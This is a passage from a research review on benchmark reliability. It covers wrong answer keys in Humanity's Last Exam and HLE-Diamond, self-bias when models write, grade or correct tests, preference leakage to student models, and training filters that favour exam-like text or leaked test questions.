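| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

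All seven models did better on the repaired questions than on the others, by 19 points for Grok but only about one for Gemini. This would happen if easy questions had entered the test because their answer keys were wrong, but there are two more possible reasons. The other questions presumably include the 689 unresolved ones, some of which no model can get right, and using models in the revision may have shifted the new keys towards answers that models tend to give.

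Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on its Qwen models, so they had an interest in the outcome. The scores do not suggest that they favoured Qwen, since Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the full test, less than the seven-model average of 9.0. However, the Qwen3-Max row of the table may contain a copying error, because its original scores are identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5 and the paper's text gives Qwen a gain of 8.9 points.

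The correction also separated those two models but otherwise left the order of the seven unchanged, so the wrong answer keys made little difference to anyone who used HLE only to rank them. Correcting the keys raised every score by 8 to 12 points, so the errors mattered much more for claims about how far models were from matching experts.

Among the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not approve at first, about 37% of the answer keys in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine were invalid. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they usually could not tell whether the key was valid.

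### The case for selecting hard questions

Despite these faults, HLE can still separate some strong models whose scores on older tests are too close to tell apart. Leading models score above 90% on MMLU, according to the peer-reviewed HLE paper. By late 2026, Scale Labs' HLE leaderboard listed 55 results, ranging from 2.7% to 54.8%. The best model led the next by more than eight points, and each of the two scores had a margin of error of about two points. The models in second, third and fourth place were too close to separate.

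The penalty for the filter models probably matters less now than it did in 2025. The six filter models are long out of date, and their successors from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have led most comparisons, including the one by Zhai and colleagues. Any penalty that carries over to those successors is too small to have put DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok ahead of them, though it could still have narrowed the gap. The organisers could estimate the effect by using their records to test current models on the questions that the filter models answered correctly as well as on those they failed. If the filtering penalised a model family, that family should do relatively better on the questions that the filter models answered correctly.

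Later models also lose points to wrong answer keys, which account for a larger share of their mistakes as they improve. Suppose a quarter of the questions have wrong keys and a model never matches them. Wrong keys would explain 28% of its mistakes if it scored 10% and 56% if it scored 55%, and a model that answered every question correctly would score 75%.

Scores are now easily high enough for this to matter. The best result on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025 was 25.3%. Queen Mary University of London reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached 38.3% a year after the organisers finalised the first version. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model used tools, so its score is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's. The true ceiling is also uncertain, because models match some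 of the faulty keys. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, models scored between 8% and 20% on the changed questions before correction.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

HLE's organisers responded to the audits with HLE-Rolling, a separate version of the benchmark that they continue to correct. They had announced it by 2025, and the Center for AI Safety released an updated version on September 17, 2026, after a year of internal checks and comments from outside experts. Scale Labs says researchers can move to it once the best models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original.

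The September version also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. This keeps the test useful for longer, but the share of wrong keys could rise again unless reviewers examined the replacements more closely than the original questions. If the organisers judged a question easy because current models gave the answer in its key, that key was probably right, and the replacements have not had that check.

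HLE-Diamond is a refined selection of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, replaced the original HLE with HLE-Diamond in its main index. HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of a model's score on that index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists the original as a legacy test.

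Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, so it missed 320 of the 1,000 questions. If 5% of the answer keys were still wrong and the model matched none of them, wrong keys would account for 50 of those misses, or about one in six. If the share of wrong keys were as high as in the original benchmark, they would account for most of the misses. An audit of those 320 questions would therefore show, with fairly little work, how well the refinement worked.

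## Benchmarks written or corrected by the kind of model they test

Adversarial filtering tends to lower the scores of the models used as filters. When a model instead writes a test's questions, corrects its answer key or grades the answers, it usually raises its own score and those of related models. Two models are related if they belong to the same family or if one was trained on the other's output. A score is circular to the extent that the tested model, or a related one, was used to determine what counts as a good question or a right answer.

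| What the relative does | Usual effect on the tested model's score |
|---|---|
| Writes questions | Up, if they suit the subjects and style it knows best |
| Chooses questions that it fails | Down |
| Supplies or corrects answers in the key | Up, deservedly where the answers are right and undeservedly where both models make the same mistake |
| Grades answers | Up, if it prefers text like its own |

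A circular score can still be accurate. If a model corrects an answer key and every correction is right, related models gain marks only for correct answers. The harm comes from mistakes and preferences that the correcting model adds to the key, because the test then rewards related models for sharing them.

### Models that write their own tests

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, complete with answer keys. All seven then took all the tests. To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, then compared this ratio with the one on a test written by people:

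self-bias = (accuracy / group average on the model's own test) − (accuracy / group average on the human test)

Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group averaged 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 would equal about six percentage points. The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time to find the source of the bias.

| What came from the tested model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
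|---|---|---|
| The answer key, for questions written by people | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions, with wording and key by another model | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The wording, for questions written by people | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The answer key matters most because a model that gets a question wrong often makes the same mistake again. Suppose model A answers a question with 12 on 80% of attempts and 15 on the rest, while model B does the reverse. Model A would match a key it wrote 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) but match B's key only 32% of the time. These figures are the same whichever answer is right. Yuan and colleagues prove that models in a group agree with their own keys, on average, at least as often as with keys drawn from the whole group.

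Some models did worse on the generated tests than on the human ones, most consistently DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. The researchers attribute this to contamination. If a model saw the human test's questions in training, its score on that test is too high, and its other scores look low by comparison. ConStat, a statistical check for contamination, flagged the DeepSeek model in both subjects. But ConStat predicts a model's score on the human test from results on synthetic tests, so it detects much the same gap that contamination is supposed to explain. If the explanation is right, contamination can also hide a model's self-bias by inflating the score used for comparison.

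In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation, where a model can both write the texts and grade the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written each text graded its translations. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

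| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model ranked itself first. The researchers define bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means that the model favours itself. They also measured the bias from writing alone, by grading with a specialised translation metric, and the bias from grading alone, by having the models judge translations of texts written by people.

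| Part played by the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grading only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and grading compound, but their figures clearly support this only for Claude. For Gemini and GPT, doing both produced more bias than writing alone but less than grading alone. The grading test used different texts, however, so its results are not directly comparable.

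The measure can also exaggerate self-preference, because the rivals whose rankings serve as the standard favour themselves too. Suppose three equally good models each rank themselves 0.2 places too high and each rival 0.1 places too low. The measured bias would be −0.3, and a third of it would come from the rivals' rankings.

The bias seems to depend on how well a model writes the language. Gemini got stuck repeating phrases in 22% of its Aymara and Bemba texts, and it was slightly better than its rivals at removing this repetition when translating them. When the models wrote in English and translated into Aymara or Bemba, no bias exceeded 0.15 places. Gemini also showed no bias on Kurdish, perhaps because it was trained on more text in Kurdish than in the other three languages. But bias can persist even in well-known languages. On chatbot questions in English and Korean, GPT's bias was about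 −0.2, much the same as its bias in Bemba, while Gemini and Claude were nearly neutral.

Self-bias matters most when the models being compared perform similarly. All three models ranked three weaker open models in the same order on Bemba, so a developer could probably have relied on any one of those rankings.

### Judges related to the source of the training data

A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 instructions. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare these "students" in pairs.

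The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher, its average is 50% and its score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%.

For students built on a Mistral model, average leakage was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. Students built on a Qwen model showed the same pattern. Every large effect involved Gemini, so being a judge's student is not enough to produce the bias. GPT-4o and Llama may write similarly or prefer similar answers.

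The researchers then varied the relationship between teacher and judge, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relationship | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |
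| Judge only chose the better of two training answers | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to filtering. It suggests that a model that selects training examples and later grades the student trained on them gives that student a modest advantage. The evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of judges. The effect was 7.7% on one test and 2.7% on the other.

The judges recognised their students' answers no better than chance, but a small classifier correctly identified a student's teacher 82% of the time. Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematical questions showed the least leakage.

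In a separate test, Li and colleagues used answers that people had already compared. They measured GPT-4's bias towards its students as the rate at which it wrongly chose a student's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected one. Changing the prompt did not reduce this bias, but adjusting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set of examples reduced it from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

### Correcting answer keys with models

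Checking a whole benchmark by hand is slow, so auditors often use models to choose questions for human review. If strong models' answers contradict the answer key, a reviewer checks the question.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, used this method to build "platinum" versions of fifteen older benchmarks. They inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong, corrected the answer key if only the key was at fault, and removed the question if it was ambiguous or contradictory. In the fourteen benchmarks without images, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected only 26 keys. No model had a perfect score on most of the corrected benchmarks, and some errors that people had dismissed as noise turned out to be real model failures.

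In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, including their instructions, software environments and grading rules. Claude flagged 25.7% of the tasks as having a major fault, meaning one that should make the task unsolvable. The rate was 13% in mathematics and 42% in safety.

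People checked 56 of the major faults and fully confirmed 73% of them, or 91% counting partial matches. An earlier version of Claude found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had identified independently. The method therefore raises some false alarms and misses perhaps a third of real faults.

Removing the tasks that Claude flagged as broken changed the rankings on several benchmarks and raised average scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 9.6%. Claude models' scores on a test filtered this way are circular, because Claude may flag a task as broken when it has misunderstood the task.

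*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six physics benchmarks, with experts making the final decisions. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions on which the original graders had rejected all of GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. Physics PhD students attributed 143 of these 250 rejections to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to graders that had rejected correct answers, and 12 to the model's mistakes. The students could see a preliminary review written by an AI model, which may have influenced them. When two students judged the same question, they disagreed 29% of the time, and a third review settled the disagreements.

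For the other two benchmarks, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed every question in the audit, whether or not the model had failed it.

| Audit | Questions checked | Result | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendrow and colleagues | Those that at least one model missed | 336 of 3,062 removed or corrected (without images) | The researchers |
| Wang and colleagues | All 34,285 sampled tasks | Major faults in 25.7% | Claude, with people checking a sample |
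| Ansari and colleagues, four benchmarks | 250 that GPT-5.6-Sol failed | 143 faulty | Physics students |
| Ansari and colleagues, two benchmarks | All 106 in the audit | 51 faulty | Specialists |

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the researchers removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model had failed all 86 in the run used for the audit, so removing them was almost certain to raise its score even if the reviewers were wrong about some of them. Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, reviewed every question in Humanity's Last Exam.

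GPT-5.6-Sol improved relative to the average of Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on all four benchmarks where its failures determined which questions were reviewed, although other models' scores rose too. On PHYBench it went from last of the three to first, probably in large part because the review replaced a grader that had rejected equivalent formulas. Specialists reviewed every question in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, and GPT-5.6-Sol's lead shrank on CMT-Benchmark and grew on CritPt.

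The CritPt result depends heavily on new answer keys. The official answers are not public, so the specialists derived their own and could use AI tools if they checked the results. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions before repairs, compared with a published 32.3% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in evaluation rather than flawed questions.

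### Wrong answers that models share with the key

Reviewing only the questions that models fail leaves out those where a model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their error counts as a lower bound.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 60 of them have wrong answer keys. The auditing model contradicts 45 of the wrong keys, and reviewers correct them all. On the other 15, it makes the same mistake as the key, so nobody checks them. Model A is related to the auditing model and makes the same 15 mistakes. Model B is equally good overall but answers those 15 questions correctly.

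| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Score before correction | 81.5% | 78.5% |
| Score after correction | 85.0% | 82.0% |

The correction raises both scores by 3.5 points, and both models deserve the full increase. But A's score goes from two points too low to 1.5 points too high, while B's is still too low. The two models are equally good, but their scores still differ by three points. The benchmark also now looks more trustworthy because experts have corrected it.

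In CMT-Benchmark, a review of only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed would have missed more than half of the faulty ones. Before the audit, the model gave at least one accepted answer to 36 of the 50 questions and failed the other 14 on all four attempts. The specialists found faults in 30 questions, so the model had apparently solved at least 16 of the faulty ones. Many of the faulty questions omitted assumptions that the model may have guessed correctly, so these faults did not necessarily make its score wrong.

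A missed error can also spread to later benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that wrong answers in the keys for GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, two widely used tests, reappear in benchmarks whose developers assumed the original keys were correct.

Agreement among models does not prove that the answer key is wrong. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every readable answer was the same and contradicted the key. The researchers treat these questions only as candidates for human review, because when two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if questions were paired at random.

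Hand checks support this caution. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a check of three disputed science questions. One was ambiguous, one only had a duplicated answer option, and independent evidence suggested that the third had a wrong answer key. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), reviewers checked questions that at most one model had answered correctly in several statistics exams. They found two wrong keys, both in the same exam, and concluded that the other questions with near-zero accuracy were hard, depended on images or referred to other questions.

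### What the remedies can do

Using models from several developers to write a benchmark reduces the advantage of any one model. Yuan and colleagues had their models pool topics, reword one another's questions and check one another's answer keys, then combined the tests. In mathematics, the first three steps reduced average self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to tests that agreed with the combined result reduced it further to 0.014. Most of the improvement probably comes from dilution, since a model that writes a seventh of the questions can favour itself only on those. Across all their experiments, the average correlation with human benchmarks rose from 0.66 to 0.83.

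Using unrelated models does much less to remove mistakes that they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which each accepts false claims and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate for both is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)]

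If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of the false claims. At a correlation of 0.26, both still accept 8.2%. Among 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found about this difference in correlation between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. The rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method of reading the models' judgments, the rate was slightly higher across families. These figures come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, not from audits of answer keys, but they suggest that a more accurate auditor may help more than an unrelated one.

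Auditors can find some shared errors without human labels by asking models about a claim and its opposite. If two models accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they certainly share an error. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It cannot catch errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

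The most direct remedy is to have people review questions that no model has flagged, and CMT-Benchmark shows that this finds faults that a review of failures would miss. Reviewers can check a random sample instead of every question. If 2% of the unflagged questions had wrong answer keys, a sample of 200 would contain about four. If reviewers found none, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%, assuming they could recognise a wrong key. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, Ansari and colleagues asked specialists to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, which should make them less likely to accept a plausible mistake.

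Developers can also report scores with and without the involvement of the tested model's relatives in making the benchmark. In the translation study, Claude came first on its own test and last on the other two. Averaged over all three tests, the ranks were 1.40 for Gemini, 1.42 for GPT and 1.49 for Claude. Without each model's own test, they were 1.48, 1.52 and 1.67. The order stayed the same, but Claude fell further behind. For a corrected benchmark, developers could repeat the review with an unrelated model's failures and see whether the ranking changed. If it didn't, favouritism would be less likely, but both versions could still contain wrong answer keys that all the models accept.

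## Training filters that favour text resembling the benchmarks

Developers use benchmarks to choose training text, so a benchmark can influence a model's score before the model is tested on it. They commonly train small models on the output of several filters and adopt the filter whose models score best. If that filter selects pages that resemble exam questions, the finished model will probably do well on exams, and its developers will cite the same benchmarks as evidence that the training text was good.

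The DCLM team used benchmark scores to choose its reference texts, and the FineWeb-Edu developers relied partly on them to set their threshold. This reliance on benchmarks is hard to avoid. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English models built at Inria, a French research institute. The developers suspected that educational filters fit models too closely to benchmarks, so they filtered web text for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness instead. But they still used the average score on five standard benchmarks to compare the resulting dataset with FineWeb-Edu.

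A higher score may mean that the filtered text taught the model more, made it familiar with the format of test questions, or contained some of those questions.

### Benchmark questions hidden among web pages

To see how filters treat benchmark questions, Godey and colleagues added 35 of them to 99,965 web documents from FineWeb and had four classifiers rank all 100,000. Fifteen of the questions came from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA. Each was a separate document that included the solution and any answer options.

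DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank them high, though less consistently, while the researchers' own classifier gave them no clear advantage. The researchers attribute these results to each classifier's training data. DCLM's examples of good text include many questions with short, direct answers, and FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt favours teaching material. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Rewriting the 35 items as ordinary paragraphs and scoring them again would show how much of the ranking depends on the question format.

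If copies of test questions are already on the web, a filter that ranks them highly can make them a larger share of the training text. As with the groups of documents in the audits, their share is multiplied by their retention rate divided by the overall retention rate. If the filter keeps every copy but only the top 5% of all documents, leaked questions become 20 times as common (1 / 0.05). DCLM kept the top 10%, which would make them 10 times as common.

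The filter's effect depends on how much of the available text the developer can train on, because the filter does not create new copies. Suppose a developer has 20 trillion tokens of web text but can train on only 1 trillion. A random selection would include a given leaked page 5% of the time, whereas a filter that ranked the page in its top 5% would always include it. A developer who could train on all 20 trillion tokens would use the page once with or without the filter.

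The factor of 20 is also based on only 25 questions, and the MMLU ones came from five subjects. Even if the questions were a random sample, the classifier's true rate could be as low as 89%, which would reduce the factor to about 18. The researchers' use of clean, separate documents creates a larger uncertainty. A leaked question on a real page may appear among advertisements, comments and other questions, and the classifier might score that page quite differently.

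### Leaked questions in finished corpora

Godey and colleagues then searched the training data of OLMo-1 and OLMo-2, two predecessors of Olmo 3. They found the exact text of 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo-2's data, compared with 1% in OLMo-1's. OLMo-2's data includes DCLM, which contains a page from an educational website that had published much of MMLU's electrical engineering section with answers and explanations.

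The 24% is a loose estimate. The search matched only the question, so the answer may not have been there too. Some matches are meaningless, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could appear in unrelated text. The search also missed copies with slightly different formatting.

The ratio of 24 to 1 happens to be close to the factor of 20, but the two figures measure different things. The 24% is the share of questions that appear at least once. A filter only removes pages, so it cannot add a question that was missing from the crawl. The increase must have come from new sources, a larger or different crawl, or pages that OLMo-1's filter discarded and DCLM's kept. The search cannot show how much each contributed.

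The models' scores do not show a clear benefit from these matches either. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model was 6.2 points more accurate on the matched MMLU questions than on the rest. But models trained on different data had larger gaps, 8.4 points for a Llama 3.1 model and 6.4 for EuroLLM. The matched questions may be easier, or they may have leaked into all three models' training data.

HellaSwag gives a slightly stronger sign of leakage. Many of its items come from the website WikiHow, and for 19% of these the researchers found the end of the prompt together with the correct continuation in OLMo-2's data. A small OLMo-2 model scored 4.3 points higher on these matched items than on WikiHow items overall, while the other seven models scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher. If leakage caused OLMo-2's larger difference, it added only about half a point to the model's score on all WikiHow items.

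Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, made a comparison better suited to judging how common test questions are in a corpus. They took samples of up to a million documents from several corpora and counted the benchmark items that shared any run of 13 words with a sample.

| Corpus | MMLU | SciQ (school science) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.37% | 0.25% |
| DCLM | 0.64% | 0.64% |
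| FineWeb-Edu | 1.39% | 4.91% |

Both model-filtered corpora, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, have more matches than C4, whose developers used hand-written rules. But DCLM has less than twice as many MMLU matches as C4. FineWeb-Edu has more than DCLM, although DCLM's classifier ranked the hidden questions higher. The corpora came from different crawls, which may explain some of this. C4 dates from 2019, a year before MMLU, so its matches cannot be copies of the finished test. They must be common phrases or text from MMLU's sources, and some of the matches in the newer corpora probably are too.

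### Selecting text to match a test

Some researchers have deliberately used a benchmark as the standard of quality. Nait Saada and colleagues included ARC-Easy, the easier ARC questions, among the reference sets they compared. Using ARC-Easy as the reference set produced the models with the highest accuracy on ARC-Easy.

Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They embedded 10 million web documents and thousands of practice questions published alongside ten standard benchmarks. For each question, they ranked all the documents by similarity, then scored each document by its best rank for any question. They trained a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% and used it to filter the whole corpus.

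They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens from each selection. They also made a version that targeted 39 other benchmarks instead.

| How the researchers chose the text | Average on the ten benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |

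Selecting text that resembled the ten benchmarks gave the best score on them and the worst on the others. The effect was more extreme in smaller runs that targeted a single benchmark. A model trained on text resembling HellaSwag scored 28.7% on MMLU, barely above guessing, while one trained on text resembling MMLU scored 53.0%. Mizrahi and colleagues call this an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. They argue that developers of ordinary filters cause the same problem more slowly, by repeatedly adjusting the filters to improve the same scores.

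Leakage does not explain these gains. Average accuracy was 62.3% when the researchers targeted the practice questions and 62.4% when they targeted the real test questions. Removing documents that overlapped with the tests lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The results also partly support the view that exam-like text teaches useful skills. A model trained on text chosen to match 39 of the benchmarks scored 65.0 on the other ten, compared with 63.3 for a model trained on unfiltered text. Scores on untargeted benchmarks usually improved as the researchers added more varied targets. However, these tests are all benchmarks, so the model may have learned habits that help with benchmarks in general. In a smaller run, targeting a collection of mathematics exercises raised the average on the ten tests from 56.0 to 60.4, about as much as targeting DCLM's reference texts. Few of the ten involve much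 mathematics, so the exercises' question-and-answer format may have contributed.

Larger training runs may reduce the problem. For text matched to the ten benchmarks, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share of documents to keep grew from 3% with 10<sup>20</sup> operations of training compute to 30% with 10<sup>23</sup>. By the same calculation as before, a filter can make a leaked question at most 33 times as common if it keeps 3% of documents, and at most 3.3 times as common if it keeps 30%. The best share grew much more slowly when they trained a fixed-size model for longer.

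### Practice with the format

Training on exam-like text can raise a model's benchmark scores even if the model has never seen the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, including choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They regard the practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable.

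One study compared 56 models that had not gone through post-training. For the same training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the difference was no longer significant.

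A second experiment suggests that much of the newer models' advantage came from the question format. Newer models had no clear advantage on ARC and HellaSwag under the standard scoring method, which uses the probability a model assigns to each answer. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, the newer models pulled ahead. If they had memorised the questions, they should have had an advantage under the standard method too.

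The mathematics result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as a format. The newer models may really have been better at mathematics until the older ones were trained on the same problems. The study also does not isolate the effect of filters, since some developers of the newer models had added instructions and answers to their pretraining data.

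### Evidence from overlap removal and a more neutral filter

Kim, Chung and colleagues tested an even simpler kind of resemblance, the frequency of individual words. Their filter kept the 20% of documents that did most to bring the corpus's word frequencies closer to those of seven benchmarks. It ignored word order, so it could not directly detect questions. A 1.34-billion-parameter model trained on DCLM text selected this way averaged 4.13 points higher on the seven benchmarks than one trained on randomly selected text.

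After the researchers removed the documents that overlapped with the tests, selected again and retrained, the gain was still 3.40 points. Leakage that a 13-word search can detect therefore explains at most about a fifth of the original gain, and part of that fifth may be chance. But the average on four benchmarks that the filter had not targeted stayed close to that of random selection, so there was little sign of a wider improvement.

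A more neutral filter seems to have lowered the benchmark scores of Godey and colleagues' models. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on six English benchmarks, while the slightly smaller OLMo-2 model averaged 77.7%. But when the models continued stories, news reports and scientific abstracts, a judge generally preferred the text from the researchers' models.

Neither result is strong evidence about the filter. The researchers name several other possible causes of the low scores, including their training code and their mixture of data, and only 54% to 65% of the training tokens were English. In their small comparison of corpora with the same training setup, the top tenth of documents ranked by their filter produced about as good results as FineWeb-Edu. The preference for their models' writing is also partly circular, because the judge was a Llama model and their filter was trained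 on another Llama model's ratings of similar qualities, such as grammar and coherence.

Godey and colleagues also trained versions of their models on the test sets. Test questions had to make up 16% of the final training mixture for a model to match a Qwen model's average score, so a few stray copies on the web would presumably raise scores much less. The training also raised the score on a medical test that the researchers had left out, from 39.4% to 56.3%, but scores on three other left-out tests changed little. Training on test questions can therefore teach a model something that carries over to a new test, though this result does not show whether the model gained medical knowledge or got better at multiple choice.

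### Separating leakage, format and skill

Leakage remains a problem in current models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 study, gave four models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. The study reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8K. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average on 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is severe, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those problems anyway.

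The study does not establish how the questions got into the training data. ERNIE sometimes wrote several questions in the same order as the test set, which suggests that its training data included copies of whole tests. A quality filter might let such copies through, but they would already have to be in the crawl.

Developers can search for leaked benchmark questions and remove them. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia checked its post-training data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the total. The removed examples matched 6% of the benchmark questions. The check covered paraphrases, which simple text searches miss, but it treated similar style as harmless, so it would leave exam-like text in place. Godey and colleagues chose not to remove leaked questions from their own data, partly because they expected to compare their models with others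 whose developers had not removed such questions thoroughly.

To find out why a filter raises scores, researchers could apply it and a more neutral filter to the same crawl, train a model on each selection, and then make the following comparisons.

| Comparison | What it would mean if the filter's advantage disappeared |
|---|---|
| Remove overlapping documents, then select and train again | The model had seen test questions |
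| Ask the same questions without answer options | The model had learned the multiple-choice format |
| Give both models the same practice before the test | The model had already had more practice at the task |
| Use benchmarks that played no part in choosing the filter | The filter suited particular tests |

Newly written or altered questions provide a further check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results for 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may also have been harder, so this kind of test is most informative when comparing two models. If the score of a model trained on DCLM's selection fell more than that of a model trained on the neutral selection, its original lead probably came partly from familiarity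 with the test. If it kept its lead on new questions in an unfamiliar format, the filter had probably selected text that teaches real skills.

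## What dataset documentation would need to record

Outsiders can check a filter only if they know which one a developer used and can see some of what it rejected. Researchers designed most of the standard forms for describing a dataset before it was common to use language models to rate training text. Two disclosure laws are newer, but they require little information about filters.

### What the existing formats cover

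Datasheets for Datasets (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions. Several are about how the developers cleaned the data, whether they saved the raw data, and whether others can get the cleaning software. A developer could answer by naming a filter model and printing its prompt, but no question specifically requires either. The question about raw data comes closest to covering rejected examples. Developers can still answer that they did not keep the raw data, as the Salamandra developers did in the datasheet for their models.

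Bender and Friedman's Data Statements, from the same year, describe why a language dataset's developers chose its texts and who the speakers and annotators were. An annotator's age, native language and training help readers judge the labels. The format has no equivalent entries for a rating model, such as its version or prompt. Google's Data Cards, from 2022, include a section on transformations such as cleaning, where developers could describe a filter in as much or as little detail as they liked.

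Croissant, a 2024 format, stores a dataset's description in machine-readable form. Its responsible AI extension has fields for the preprocessing protocol and for machine annotation tools, where a developer could name the model that rated the data. But both fields take free text, so a program could not reliably use them to find every corpus that Llama 3 had filtered.

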